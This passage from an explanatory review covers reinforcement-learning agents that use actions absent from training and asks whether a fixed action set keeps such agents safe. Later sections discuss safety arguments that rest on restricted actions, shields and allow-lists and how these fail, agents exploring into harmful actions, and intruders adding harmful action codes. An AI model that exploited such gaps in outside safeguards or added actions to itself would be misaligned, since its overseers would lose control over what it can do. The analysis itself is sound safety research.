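| Lower legs cut off | steps in place | after 7–8 seconds, swings its thighs widely and walks on its knees |
| Four-legged robot upright on its rear legs | falls | walks on the third trial |

None of the generated robots had three legs, and the stilts made the legs longer relative to the body than any in training. Cutting off the lower legs removed four of the robot's joints, so four of the network's outputs stopped having any effect. The network received no signal that this had changed.

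The upright robot had the least time to react. Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) explains that the policy controlled it as if it were a small humanoid. Humanoids have ankle motors and broad feet, but this robot stood on two points, so it fell before the policy could adjust. The policy kept the falls in memory, and on the third attempt the robot walked and withstood pushes.

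These results are hard to weigh because Liu and colleagues describe them in words and videos, without the number of attempts. A policy with no memory that could balance on two points in one attempt out of three would still fall twice and then succeed about 15 per cent of the time (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅓). *PolyMorph* (2026), which trains one policy for many legged robots, reports the number of trials. Its policy appears to have succeeded in seven of 10 trials on a physical three-legged robot absent from training. Its two-legged configuration lost its balance and failed, which the paper attributes to point-like feet and a high centre of mass. The same features made LocoFormer's upright robot difficult.

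Skild AI's staff reported all of LocoFormer's scores, recovery times and computing requirements. The Conference on Robot Learning accepted the paper after peer review, which does not normally involve rerunning experiments. Another comparison, in which a robot controlled by a specialist policy flipped over after losing its lower legs, comes from Skild AI's blog.

According to the project page for *LocoFormer* (2025), the policy may adapt too slowly to a sudden change when controlling difficult bodies, partly because each robot's body stays the same throughout a training episode. This fits Run and Ding's argument that histories from unchanging tasks can teach a model to rely on old evidence for too long. It also makes the switch from rolling to walking more notable, since the network was not trained on wheels that fail partway through an episode.

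### Did the policy identify the body or just walk robustly?

A high score on the first try has at least three possible explanations. The policy may have learned a cautious gait that suits almost any body. It may infer what it needs from its current observation, since a heavy robot sags and a weak joint lags behind its target. Or it may infer the body from its past commands and their results, as Liu and colleagues' account of long-context adaptation implies, and only this explanation requires a long memory.

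Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, show how easily a test can fail to separate these. In their example, a hidden wind pushes an agent on a grid towards one wall. In the open, the agent drifts, so its position already hints at the wind, while against the wall the wind has no visible effect. In both cases, the agent gains little from also knowing the wind's direction.

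They measure this with a quantity called predictive headroom, the amount of information that the hidden parameter θ adds to a prediction of the next state when the current state and action are already known:

$$\text{headroom} = I(\theta;\, s' \mid s, a)$$

If headroom is near zero, a predictor without memory can do about as well as one that identifies θ. Smirnov and colleagues calculated it for three simulated environments in which an agent acts at random. In *Wind*, a hidden wind moves the agent. In *Resistance*, actions fail with a hidden probability. In *Attractor*, one of four hidden corners pulls on a moving point. The figures are in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits:

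| Environment | Information from θ if the state held no clues | Headroom once the state's clues count |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 0.109 |

In Wind and Attractor, the hidden parameter matters a lot, but the state reveals most of it. In Resistance, the parameter makes little difference. Smirnov and colleagues then moved the agent to a random position and direction every 10 steps without changing the wind, which raised headroom from 0.078 to 0.411. Moving it every two steps raised headroom to 0.723. In Attractor, resetting only the position raised headroom from 0.112 to 0.143, while also setting the speed to zero raised it to 0.473, so much of the evidence about the hidden parameter was in the agent's speed.

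By this standard, LocoFormer's score of 0.96 is weak evidence that the policy inferred which body it was controlling. The simulated bodies varied widely, but the policy may not have needed to identify them, and because specialists scored 0.99, memory had hardly any room to improve the score.

The gain from practice is better evidence. When a robot falls and starts again, its pose and speed no longer reflect the previous trial, as with Smirnov and colleagues' resets. The weights don't change either, so if the trials start alike, any improvement must come from the record of earlier trials. On TRON1, the score rose from 0.87 to 0.96 after five seconds of practice, and the robot fell in early trials before it learned to stay up. The average gain over all ten robots is only 0.02, and TRON1 accounts for about two-fifths of it.

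In a harder test that left more room for improvement, Liu and colleagues doubled the range of random variation and measured how long generated robots stayed upright in six-second runs, with 50,000 runs per setting. Robots in all four families stayed up longer after more practice. They kept improving for several seconds, whereas earlier kinds of policy stopped improving within a few hundred milliseconds.

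Another analysis tracked the average output of the network's second layer over 4,096 runs with four humanoids. The averages were similar during the first second and formed separate clusters by the fifth. The network's internal state therefore comes to differ between bodies, but by then the bodies are also moving differently, so a network that used only its current observation could show some of the same separation.

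Smirnov and colleagues' measure doesn't establish whether LocoFormer uses its memory to adapt. They studied random actions in simple environments, not trained policies or physical robots. Headroom also concerns prediction rather than reward, so a policy might ignore available information because one gait is good enough for every body. A direct test would give TRON1 the record of a different robot, or clear the memory between trials, and compare the scores. Run and Ding propose the first test, but Liu and colleagues report neither.

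### How much history a robot needs

For known kinds of damage on a known robot, a short history may be enough. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing (2026)* varied the number of observations that a four-legged robot's policy received from one to seven. Going from one to two, which lets the policy compare successive observations, brought the largest improvement, and adding more helped little.

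*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) uses one network to estimate the limits of a Go2's joints and the mass of its trunk from the last 20 steps, and a second network to control the robot using these estimates. After a sudden change, the estimates became accurate within 0.4 seconds. In simulation, this system did substantially better than a policy that, like LocoFormer, turns its history directly into actions. A physical Go2, which weighs 15.7 kilograms, kept walking with one leg locked and with a load of 5 kilograms, while policies without adaptation failed.

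This is good evidence that a single robust gait is not always enough, because some damage requires a robot to change its gait. However, the policy without adaptation received the description of an undamaged Go2, and this false information may have made it perform worse than a policy that received no description. Li and colleagues also tested only two kinds of change on one robot. Their estimator outputs only the quantities it learned to estimate, so it cannot indicate that a robot is on stilts. LocoFormer does not rely on a fixed list of possible faults, but it took seconds to adapt, while their system took less than half a second.

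### Humanoids without a long memory

Xue and colleagues give the clearest sign that a policy can control an unfamiliar robot with little inference. Their policy, XHugWBC, receives only the last five observations and a graph of how the robot's joints connect. In simulation, it kept 12 kinds of humanoid upright in every run, though the test was lenient, counting a run as a success if the torso leaned less than 80 degrees. The policy also followed speed commands fairly well, with an average forward error of 0.084 metres per second against 0.060 for specialist policies. Its return was about 85 per cent of the specialists'. After fine-tuning on each robot, its return was about 10 per cent higher than theirs.

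Xue and colleagues excluded the 12 robots from training, though they used one of them, the 29-joint G1, as the template for the training robots. They also tested seven physical humanoids five times each, commanding them to walk forward at 0.6 metres per second for 10 seconds. All seven walked, but their speed errors were 27 to 108 per cent larger than in simulation. The increase was smallest for a 23-joint G1 and largest for the Dobot Atom, which missed its target speed by 0.131 metres per second.

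XHugWBC shows that good first-try control of unseen humanoids is possible with five observations and a description of the body. This is another reason to look for evidence of LocoFormer's adaptation in the later trials and the altered robots. It doesn't show that LocoFormer's memory is unnecessary, because the two systems have not been given the same test and LocoFormer doesn't receive a description of the body.

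### A motor that is not on the list

If an engineer fits a Go2 with a motorized tail and LocoFormer's list has no entry for a tail, the network cannot move it, however much the robot practises. The engineer could connect the tail to an entry that four-legged robots leave unused, such as a humanoid's elbow. But that output had no effect on four-legged robots during training, so the network would have had no reason to learn useful values for it on those bodies. Adding an entry to the list would bring back the problem of the grid robot's jump.

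Every motor command LocoFormer can output on an unfamiliar robot was also available in training, so none is an unseen action under the definitions used so far. LocoFormer adapts to the different effects these commands have on the new robot.

*X-WBC* (Zhang, Gu and Zhang, 2026) avoids the shared list. It trains nine kinds of humanoid together, with a common transformer between small input and output networks specific to each robot. Training them together raised the success rate only slightly, from 97.7 to 98.6 per cent on the G1 and from 92.2 to 93.2 per cent on the larger H2, both on movements from the training data. The design sets no fixed limit on the number of joints, but a tenth robot would need new, untrained input and output networks, as with Vintix II.

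LocoFormer can run on a new robot immediately, as long as the robot's joints fit the list. Its physical tests disabled or removed motors by locking knees and cutting off legs, and in one case restored wheels that had stopped working. None of the tests added a motor the robot had never had.

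## What the systems have in common and where they differ

LocoFormer adapted when its existing motors had new effects, and it never received a new motor. Most of the other systems received new actions, but they differ in what was new and how the agent got information about it. The table compares seven systems. LAICA represents the methods that train the agent further, which also include AACL and MORPHIN.

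| System | What is new | Source of information | Who supplies it | Do weights change? | Largest test | Main failure or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAICA | Actions that join the old ones | Random trials, then rewards | The agent | Yes | 1,843 software tools | Probably no help with unrelated actions |
| 2020 method | The whole action set | About 1,000 recordings per tool | Researchers | No | 10,000 products | Poor towers with unfamiliar kinds of block |
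| AGLO | The whole action set | 5 to 9 recordings per tool | Researchers | No | 2,111 tools | Misses the goal in most episodes |
| AGILE | Tools and their combinations | Recordings or product data, and the list of available actions | Researchers | No | 1,605 tools, 5 activators | Fails most tool puzzles |
| SymLA | Extra arms, shuffled controls | Its own trials | The agent | No | 12 arms | No better than chance on 2 arms after training on 12 |
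| Headless-AD | Unseen moves, extra arms, new order | Its own trials | The agent | No | 125 moves | Codes overlap in very large sets |
| LocoFormer | New effects of familiar commands | Its own trials | The agent | No | 10 simulated robots, 4 physical | Cannot use a motor missing from its list |

Where the fourth column lists "Researchers," the researchers may have to do a lot of work. Alchihabi and colleagues point out that domain experts typically design the interactions for such recordings by hand. Even when the agent gathers its own information, someone else has connected the action and, for Headless-AD, added the action's code to the list.

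### Why the scores do not form a ranking

The scores reported for LocoFormer, Headless-AD and AGLO do not show which generalizes best, because they measure different things. LocoFormer's 0.96 is the average distance a robot covered towards its goal, on a scale where specialists reach 0.99. Headless-AD's 0.87 is its success rate at finding a hidden cell, where a variant that behaved almost randomly reached 0.25. AGLO's 23 per cent is the share of puzzles in which a ball reached its goal, and its tests include no comparison with random tool choices or a full set of recordings.

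Three of the systems use the CREATE simulator, but under different conditions. AGILE's tools need activators, and AGLO's come with only five recordings each. The 2020 method reaches the goal in 3 per cent of AGLO's Push episodes, but this is weak evidence of how it performs with a thousand recordings per tool.

Headless-AD and the 2020 method were also tested in related environments. Sinii and colleagues' Darkroom was partly inspired by Jain and colleagues' grid, and in both environments each action is a short sequence of moves. But Darkroom hides the goal, so the agent has to find it as well as learn the moves. Neither system has been tested in the other's environment.

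Even on a common task, the systems would be hard to compare because they use different amounts of data about new actions. For 50 new CREATE tools, the 2020 method uses 51,200 test launches before its first puzzle, while AGLO uses 250. A puzzle allows at most 30 actions, so an agent that learns by trial could make about 1,700 full attempts with 51,200 interactions, but only eight with 250. A fair comparison would give every system the same unseen tools and the same total number of interactions, counting both recordings and trials. Alchihabi and colleagues cite Headless-AD but compare AGLO only with two versions of the 2020 method.

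### What replaced the output slot

A DQN reserves a group of weights for each action. Five of the seven systems apply one shared rule to every action instead, which in outline is

$$u_a = f_\theta(s,\, x_a,\, C)$$

Here $u_a$ is the action's score, $s$ is the state, $x_a$ is the network's input about action $a$, and $C$ is the record of recent experience. The 2020 method and AGLO compute $x_a$ from recordings and do not use $C$. AGILE adds information about the other available actions. In Headless-AD, $x_a$ is a random code, so all the agent's information about the action is in $C$. SymLA also has no description of the action, and the memories of its connections take the place of $C$.

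The other two systems generalize only partly to unseen actions. LAICA needs new weights for every new action, though only in its map, and LocoFormer keeps a fixed list of outputs, one per joint.

### Variety in training

A shared rule can take a new action as input and still score it inaccurately, so most of the systems also train on a varied supply of actions. The 2020 method provides a different sample of tools in each episode, AGLO creates synthetic actions, Headless-AD changes the action codes at every training step, and LocoFormer trains on about 100,000 generated robots. LAICA is the exception, because it learns from whichever actions have become available so far.

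The strongest evidence that training variety causes the generalization comes from experiments that removed or reduced that variety. The 2020 method did worse on unseen tools without its random samples, AGLO did worse without its synthetic actions, and SymLA did worse on larger bandits after training with only two arms. For LocoFormer, Liu and colleagues hypothesize that variety helps because a policy trained on very different robots has to learn to identify the one it controls. None of the policies they compared with LocoFormer was trained on a smaller variety of robots and then tested on a new one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

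The training actions also have to vary in the right ways. Shuffling a robot's controls produces many new arrangements but never adds a jump action, and training on thousands of tilted ramps does not prepare an agent for a tool that breaks after its third use. Jain and colleagues expect that a larger and more diverse set of training tools would improve results on unfamiliar kinds of tool, but they did not test this.

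### How far the actions were from training

The systems usually did worse on less familiar actions. The 2020 method had more trouble with unfamiliar kinds of tool and block than with new variants of familiar ones, Headless-AD did slightly worse on moves of an unfamiliar length, and LocoFormer's first attempt went worst on TRON1, a robot with no ankle joints. AGLO and AGILE were tested mainly on new variants of familiar tools, and LAICA's new actions were a random sample from the same pool as its old ones, so nobody knows how well these three would handle less familiar actions.

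The papers share no unit for how far unseen actions are from the training actions. Jain and colleagues measured the angle between tools and the distance between their representations, Sinii and colleagues changed how many cells a move covers, and Liu and colleagues doubled the range of random variation. The smoothness assumption of Chandak and colleagues suggests a more general measure, the difference between the next-state probabilities of two actions. But this measures how much the outcomes overlap, not how far apart they are. In a grid without randomness, any two moves that end in different cells have the maximum difference of 2, whether the cells are neighbours or at opposite ends of the room. If such moves can lie arbitrarily close together in the action space, no finite ρ satisfies the assumption. The measure is therefore useful only where outcomes are random enough to overlap.

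### Who adds the actions

None of the seven systems extends its own action set. Chandak and colleagues say this of LAICA, whose new actions arrive through an external process that the agent neither knows nor controls. Researchers add the tools in CREATE and the arms in a bandit. In Headless-AD, the set is a list of codes that someone places before the interaction history, and Sinii and colleagues warn that unauthorized users could add harmful actions to it.

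In some related systems, the agent helps expand its own set of actions. Chandak and colleagues describe earlier work by Mandel and colleagues in which a learning system asks humans for new actions only in the states where a new action is most likely to improve its performance. The humans decide what those actions are. The exploring robot of Sastry and colleagues adds destinations to its own tree as it maps an area, but its only new actions are traveling to those points.

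Chandak and colleagues also count options that an agent creates, which are reusable sequences of existing actions, as new actions. LAICA's tests contained none. An option can make a distant goal much easier to find, but it can only produce effects that its component moves could already produce in sequence. The grid's 1,024 skills, for example, all consist of the same four moves. An agent that builds its own skills could therefore find a plan its designers did not expect, but it would not gain access to any new device.

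### Two buttons and no clue

An agent can use a new action well only if it gets some information about the action's effect, no matter who added the action. For example, suppose an engineer adds two buttons to a robot. One opens a door and earns a reward of 1, and the other does nothing. The buttons look alike, and nothing in the robot's training shows which is more likely to work.

Let $q$ be the probability that the robot presses the left button first. It has no information that depends on the wiring, so $q$ is the same whichever button works. Averaged over the two possible labelings, its chance of success is

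$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

No amount of training, memory or computing power changes this result, because $q$ cancels out. A policy can do better under one labeling only by doing worse by the same amount under the other. The two-armed bandits from Kirsch and colleagues are a noisy version of this problem. Averaged over both positions of the good arm, an agent that always pulls the first arm does no better than one that pulls at random.

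The limit applies only to the first press. If a robot can see whether the door opens and uses that result, it is right from the second press onwards and earns 9.5 on average over 10 presses. A robot that cannot use the result has the same odds at every press and earns 5 on average. In-context adaptation therefore reduces the average loss here from 5 to 0.5, which is the unavoidable loss from the first press.

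Run and Ding write the ideal use of a record as a formula that makes the same point more generally. Let ξ stand for a hidden fact, such as which button works. After a record $C$ of observations, actions and rewards, the agent's belief should be

$$b(\xi) \propto p(\xi) \prod_{(o,a,r,o') \in C} p_\xi(o', r \mid o, a)$$

The first factor, $p(\xi)$, is the agent's prior belief, and the product is the evidence from its trials. Before any trials, the product is empty, so the agent's belief equals the prior, which has to come from training or a description.

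A prior can mislead an agent as well as help it. Suppose one of two arms gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and training has made an agent 95 per cent sure that the first arm is the better one. If the second arm is actually better, one unrewarded pull of the first arm lowers the agent's confidence only to 68 per cent, and another lowers it to 19 per cent. An agent that began at 50 per cent would drop to 10 per cent after one unrewarded pull.

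### Formal results that support or qualify the argument

Jain and colleagues say in their problem statement that zero-shot transfer requires additional input that shows what the actions are like. Chandak and colleagues similarly see "very little hope" of using past experience if new actions may be completely arbitrary, so they introduce smoothness.

Even if similar actions have similar effects, LAICA's agent cannot tell in advance what a new action does, because it sees only the action's label and not the point in the underlying action space that the label stands for. Chandak and colleagues therefore expect performance to drop when a batch of new actions arrives, since the agent may at first use them at the wrong times. They divide the agent's total shortfall over its lifetime into the loss while the action map adapts, the loss while the policy improves, and a remainder that the architecture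 can never remove. The first two losses shrink only as the agent gathers experience.

If the agent knew a new action's distance $d$ from a familiar one, smoothness would limit the difference in the probability of any particular outcome to at most $\rho d/2$. For example, if the familiar action damages the robot in 1 per cent of cases and $\rho d$ is 0.1, the new action does so in at most 6 per cent. When $\rho d$ reaches 2, the bound allows any probability, and the agent can only guess. Nobody has measured $\rho$ for tools like those in CREATE, so the example shows only how knowledge of an old action could limit the risk of a new one.

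Boutilier and colleagues' proof that Q-learning is sound with varying action sets does not contradict any of this, because they assume that the available actions are drawn from a known, finite base set. As Chandak and colleagues point out, an agent in that setting may encounter every action it will ever have within one long episode, after which some actions may be unavailable at times but none are new.

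Even the best strategies lose some payouts while finding out which arm is good. In Duan and colleagues' test with 10 arms and 100 pulls, the Gittins index averaged 82.8 payouts. If payout rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which fits the average of 49.9 for random choice, the best of 10 arms would give about 91 payouts in 100 pulls. The Gittins index therefore lost about eight payouts to exploration.

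### Counting the harmful trials

Lost payouts are a mild harm. Suppose the engineer adds $K$ new controls, of which one is useful, $h$ are harmful and the rest do nothing. The robot has no information about which is which, so it tries them in random order and stops when it finds the useful one.

Each of the $h$ harmful controls is as likely to come before the useful one as after it, so the robot tries $h/2$ harmful controls on average. It avoids all of them only if the useful control comes first among these $h + 1$ controls, which has a probability of $1/(h+1)$. With four harmful controls, the robot tries two on average and is equally likely to try any number from zero to four, with a 20 per cent chance of each.

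The total number of controls does not affect either result. The search takes 5.5 trials on average with 10 controls and 500.5 with 1,000, but the extra trials all fall on controls that do nothing. Harm grows with the total only if the number of harmful controls grows too.

If all arrangements of the controls are equally likely, every search order does as well on average as a random one, so the robot's only choice is whether to search at all. If the useful control is worth $g$ and each of the $h$ harmful controls does damage $c$ when tried, searching is worthwhile only when $g > ch/2$. With four harmful controls, $g$ must be greater than $2c$.

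These results depend on several assumptions, and changing them can raise or lower the harm:

- One trial reveals what a control does. If the useful control works only half the time, the robot may pass over it, try everything else and come back. With four harmful controls, the average then rises from 2 to 3.
- Only one control is useful. With two, the average falls to $h/3$, or 1.33, and the chance of no harm rises to 33 per cent.
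- A trial reveals nothing about other controls. This is true of Headless-AD's perpendicular codes. If all four harmful controls looked alike and the robot avoided the rest after one accident, the average would fall to 0.8, but the chance of no harm would still be 20 per cent.
- The robot survives its mistakes. If the first harmful trial destroys it, it never reaches the useful control in 80 per cent of cases.
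- Controls work alone. The cannon and the fire in AGILE's puzzles do nothing separately, so an agent would have to test combinations, and 10 controls form 45 pairs.

Existing systems would often try harmful actions more times than this calculation gives, because they do not stop at the first useful action. Headless-AD tried an average of 57 of the 70 actions in Darkroom, where its settings favoured trying many. If four of the 70 had been harmful and as likely to be tried as the others, it would have tried about 3.3 of them. LAICA's agent acts at random while it updates its map. In the maze, it may take 75,000 steps with 256 actions, or about 290 steps per action. If four of those actions were harmful, it would take harmful actions more than 1,100 times.

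### True and false descriptions

A description can change these figures before the first trial. The table covers the case where four controls are harmful and the robot follows the description until a trial contradicts it, then tries the remaining controls at random.

| Description | Average harmful trials | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 20% |
| True: limits the search to the useful control and two harmful ones | 1 | 33% |
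| True: identifies the useful control | 0 | 100% |
| False: marks a harmful control as the useful one | 2.5 | 0% |
| False: marks the useful control as harmful, so the robot leaves it until last | 4 | 0% |

An unreliable description can still be better than none. Suppose it identifies the useful control with probability $r$ and otherwise points to a harmful one. The average number of harmful controls tried is then $(1-r)(h+1)/2$, which is lower than the $h/2$ expected without a description when $r > 1/(h+1)$. With four harmful controls, a description that is right more than one time in five reduces the harm. For the two buttons, where a robot without memory has no second chance, the description has to be right more than half of the time. The robot cannot tell from the description how reliable it is, so it also needs information about the source.

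Run and Ding define the value of a piece of context as the difference between the expected return with it and without it. For a single press of the two buttons, a true description is worth +0.5 and a false one −0.5. A recording that was accurate when it was made can also have a negative value once the controls have changed. Liu and colleagues trained LocoFormer without a description of its body partly because precise measurements take a lot of work and go out of date as a robot wears.

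The harm from a false description also depends on whether the agent can notice the error. In the table, marking a harmful control as the useful one raises the average only from 2 harmful trials to 2.5, because the robot tries other controls after the first accident. The 2020 policy has no record of earlier results, so it can choose an overrated harmful tool again at the next step unless the screen has changed enough to lower the tool's score.

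## How much safety a fixed set of actions still gives

All the harmful trials counted above required someone to have connected a harmful control. A robot without that control cannot press it, however misleading its descriptions are. This protection is the main appeal of a fixed set of actions, and several writers on AI safety have relied on it.

### Who relies on restricted actions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described four forms that a highly capable AI might take: oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, an oracle only answers questions. Genies carry out commands, and sovereigns act on their own. Of these, the oracle can take the fewest kinds of action, and SuperSummary's study guide lists it as the form that people could contain.

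The debate about tools owes much to a 2012 essay by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Superintelligence 16*, from the same reading group, quotes it at length. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to a driver, who can ignore it. An agent would calculate the best action in the same way but then execute it. The tool and the agent can therefore be equally competent, and the tool is safer because it can't carry out the action itself.

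Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that a collection of specialized AI services could do everything people want from a general agent. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described a service as a task done in bounded time with bounded resources. When people need something new, developers design, test and deploy another service, so the product does not extend itself. Besides restricting actions, Drexler's constraints limit the information a system receives and use resets to control what it retains. His case for safety would therefore not fail if agents became good at using new actions, though it depends on people deciding what each product can do.

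A participant in the reading group made the most direct case for a curated list, which is to choose the agent's actions so that any combination of them is safe. They also warned that an agent with enough actions to combine becomes unpredictable and possibly catastrophic.

Others doubt that restricted actions are enough. Bostrom thought that a tool's internal search could find dangerous solutions or develop agent-like behaviour that nobody planned. *Superintelligence 16* also reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute Karnofsky was criticizing, replied to him that a harmless tool would be hard to specify formally. *Tools versus agents* describes a dangerous plan that might look to its reader like a list of ordinary steps, such as funding a laboratory or emailing a politician. The reader would depend on the tool's own summary to judge those steps. Even Drexler concedes that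 some configurations of safe components could behave in unexpected ways, and he sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

### The argument and its premises

The case for a fixed repertoire has three premises:

1. Harm needs an action that causes it.
2. The agent can issue only the actions in its set.
3. No action or sequence of actions in the set causes the harm.

If all three are true, the agent cannot cause the harm, however capable it is.

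Harm requires an action only if waiting counts as an action. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a hot-water tank whose controller can only open or close the inlet valve. Up to one litre per second flows out whatever the controller does, so the tank can run dry if the valve stays closed. Doing nothing by default is safer for a route planner, but not for this controller.

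The research on unseen actions does not affect the claim that an agent with a fixed action set can issue only the actions in that set. Better generalization helps the agent use whatever is in the set but does not add to it. The 2020 policy divides all its probability among the tools on its list, so π(a|s, 𝒜) is exactly zero for any other tool. Headless-AD compares its output only with the codes on its list, and LocoFormer has no output for a motor missing from its list.

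Most of the difficulty lies in the claim that no sequence causes harm. Let $R(\mathcal{A})$ be all the states that an agent could bring about with any sequence of actions from the set 𝒜, and let $H$ be the harmful states. The claim then reads

$$R(\mathcal{A}) \cap H = \emptyset$$

A short list of actions can have a very large $R$. An agent that chooses among four moves 20 times has about 1.1 trillion possible sequences. A single action such as "type a command" gives access to almost everything the computer can do. For a system that only displays text, $R$ must also include what people do after reading it, as the email and laboratory examples in *Tools versus agents* illustrate.

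Adding an action can enlarge $R$ but never shrink it. A claim that was true at the start therefore stays true if the list is frozen and the actions keep their effects. Worn wheels could change those effects, and so change $R$, even if the list stays the same.

The claim does not hold for many useful agents, even at the start. The tank controller has only two actions, but it can flood the tank by keeping the valve open or empty it by keeping the valve closed. Such an agent needs limits on when it may use each action, as well as on which actions it has.

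### Protection through incompetence

Research on generalization to unseen actions weakens a second argument for trusting a fixed set of actions, which people may rely on without stating it. The argument is that even if a mistake, an attack or an upgrade adds an action, the agent would lack the competence to do much with it, because a conventional network has no trained weights for that action.

How much the research weakens the safety argument for a fixed set of actions depends on the kind of action. Agents with frozen weights used unseen tools and moves well when these resembled the ones in training, but AGLO and AGILE still failed most of their tool puzzles, and the 2020 policy built poor towers from unfamiliar kinds of block. All these tests took place in simulators. The results refute the general claim that trained agents cannot use added actions, but they are weak evidence that an agent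 could exploit an action unlike any it trained with. None of the experiments measured damage to anything except the agent's own score.

An agent's incompetence protects mainly against harms that take several correct steps, and does little to prevent accidents that a single action can cause. Suppose an agent presses one of 10 buttons at random at every step, and one button starts a fire. The chance that it presses this button within 50 steps is 99.5 per cent. If a fire takes three particular presses in a row, the chance falls below 5 per cent. An agent that understands the buttons could avoid both fires or reliably start the three-step one, depending on which earns more reward.

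Sinii and colleagues warn in their paper's impact statement that Headless-AD might perform harmful actions before learning that they are inappropriate, and that it may take a while to understand an action that differs greatly from those in training. An unfamiliar action could therefore cause harm repeatedly, in addition to the two accidents that even an efficient search among four harmful controls causes on average.

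They also call for strong safeguards against unauthorized users who might add harmful action codes. With a conventional network, an intruder who wanted the agent to use a new action well would have to train the network further. With Headless-AD, the intruder would only have to connect the action and add its code to the list, and the agent would learn to use it by itself. Inspecting the codes would not reveal the intrusion because they are random numbers, so a safeguard has to check which device or program each entry triggers.

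### Can an engineer test a finite set completely?

A short list of actions also seems to help because an engineer can try each one before deployment and remove the harmful ones. With 10 actions, this would take 10 tests if each action had the same effect every time.

In the water tank, whether opening the valve is safe depends on the water level. The tank overflows at 100 litres, an open valve lets in up to two litres per second, and the controller must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. If the valve opens at 93 litres, the level can rise to at most 99 in those three seconds, but from 94 it can reach 100. A test at 50 litres would not reveal this danger.

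Whether an action is acceptable can also depend on what the agent did earlier. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) studies systems that cannot avoid all risk and must keep the probability of a bad outcome below a limit. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent and a robot's route offers two shortcuts, each with a 6 per cent chance of a crash. Either shortcut is acceptable alone, but taking both gives a risk of 11.6 per cent. The second is therefore acceptable only if the robot did not take the first, so testing the second shortcut alone cannot show whether it is acceptable.

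Heck and colleagues also prove that no safeguard can keep every agent within such a limit without interfering with some agents that already stay within it. In their example, the agent is equally likely to be sent to either of two places, and the limit is 50 per cent. Each place offers a safe action and a disastrous one. An agent that would choose disaster in only one place stays within the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both is certain to fail. A safeguard has data from only one run, which doesn't show what the agent would have done in the other place. If it permits the disastrous action in both places, the second kind of agent always fails. If it blocks the action in either place, it interferes with an agent that would have chosen disaster only there and so was within the limit.

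Actions can depend on one another as well, like the hammer that made a useless nail valuable or the cannon that works only with fire. When an engineer adds an action, the old tests remain valid for sequences of old actions, provided that the addition did not alter their effects. But the number of sequences that contain the new action grows quickly with their length:

| Length of sequence | With 10 actions | With 11 actions | New sequences to test |
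|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 121 | 21 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,331 | 331 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 161,051 | 61,051 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 25.9 billion | 15.9 billion |

For sequences of ten steps, the eleventh action creates more untested cases than the first ten actions had in total.

An engineer can still test a small system completely by analysing a model of it instead of trying action sequences one by one. Alshiekh and colleagues combined the tank's safety rules with a coarse model of its water level and obtained a game with 602 states. A program can find the states from which the controller can always avoid a violation, however long the sequence of actions. The tank has only two actions and about 100 levels, so a robot with many tools and a camera would need a far larger or far coarser model.

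Unseen-action methods also remove a delay that left time for testing. An engineer who retrains a conventional agent on a new action can test the agent before redeploying it. With the 2020 method, the agent can use a new tool at the next step, so anyone who wants a test first has to require one.

### Would an agent that understands an action avoid its harms?

Generalization may also make agents safer. An agent that can predict what a new action does can avoid the action if it would cause damage, whereas a robot with an untrained output for that action might jump into walls.

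Understanding alone does not produce this choice, which also depends on the reward. In Jain and colleagues' illustration of their method, an agent that has seen recordings of an unfamiliar blade cutting objects can infer that the blade is sharp and pick it to cut vegetables. The same inference would lead the agent to pick the blade for any other task in which cutting earns a reward.

The rewards in these experiments depended little or not at all on harm to others. If a move in Headless-AD's Darkroom had broken something, the record would have contained the same coordinates and the same reward of 0 as for a harmless miss, so the model could not have learned to avoid that move, however well it used the record.

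The reward therefore needs a term for the harm in question. In outline, the agent would have to maximize

$$r_{\text{task}} - \kappa\, h$$

where $h$ is the damage an action does and κ is the weight of that damage. Suppose a trampoline has a utility of 2 and a fan that knocks over a lamp has a utility of 2.5, because it gets the ball to the goal more often. If κ is 0, the softmax gives the fan 62 per cent of the probability. If training with a positive κ has lowered the fan's utility by 3, its share falls to 7.6 per cent. The agent now usually leaves the lamp standing, but it still picks the fan about once in 13 choices.

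The term also has to cover the right outcomes. A participant in the reading group imagined a route planner that sends drivers on different routes to reduce congestion and learns from feedback. If nobody counts a failure to arrive against a route, the planner could come to favour roads with more accidents, even though its only action would still be to display a route.

A correct reward would not be enough for unseen actions, either. The agent must also have encountered harmful actions in training to learn what they look like. The 2020 method needs recordings that show the damage, and a test ball launched at a fan does not reveal what the fan does to a lamp. Headless-AD imitates recorded learners, so its training histories would have to include learners that were penalized for a harmful action and then avoided it. Even then, it would have to take an unfamiliar harmful action at least once before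 its record showed the penalty. A policy that reads accurate recordings could avoid even the first accident, so the hopeful reply is more convincing for description-based agents than for agents that learn by trial.

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning do not rely on penalties alone. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that punishing unsafe actions does not guarantee that the final policy avoids them. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that methods that automatically adjust the weight of a penalty often work well in practice but cannot provably guarantee safety at any given time.

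### Safeguards outside the agent

An allow-list is a list of permitted actions that a separate program enforces. The agent's weights don't affect it, so better generalization does not weaken it. It fails if the wrong person can edit it, if an entry is too broad, or if the approved actions are dangerous in combination. It also makes an agent less useful, because someone has to approve each addition. *Superintelligence 16* notes that if people are slow and rare compared with AI systems, there may be strong pressure to automate human decisions.

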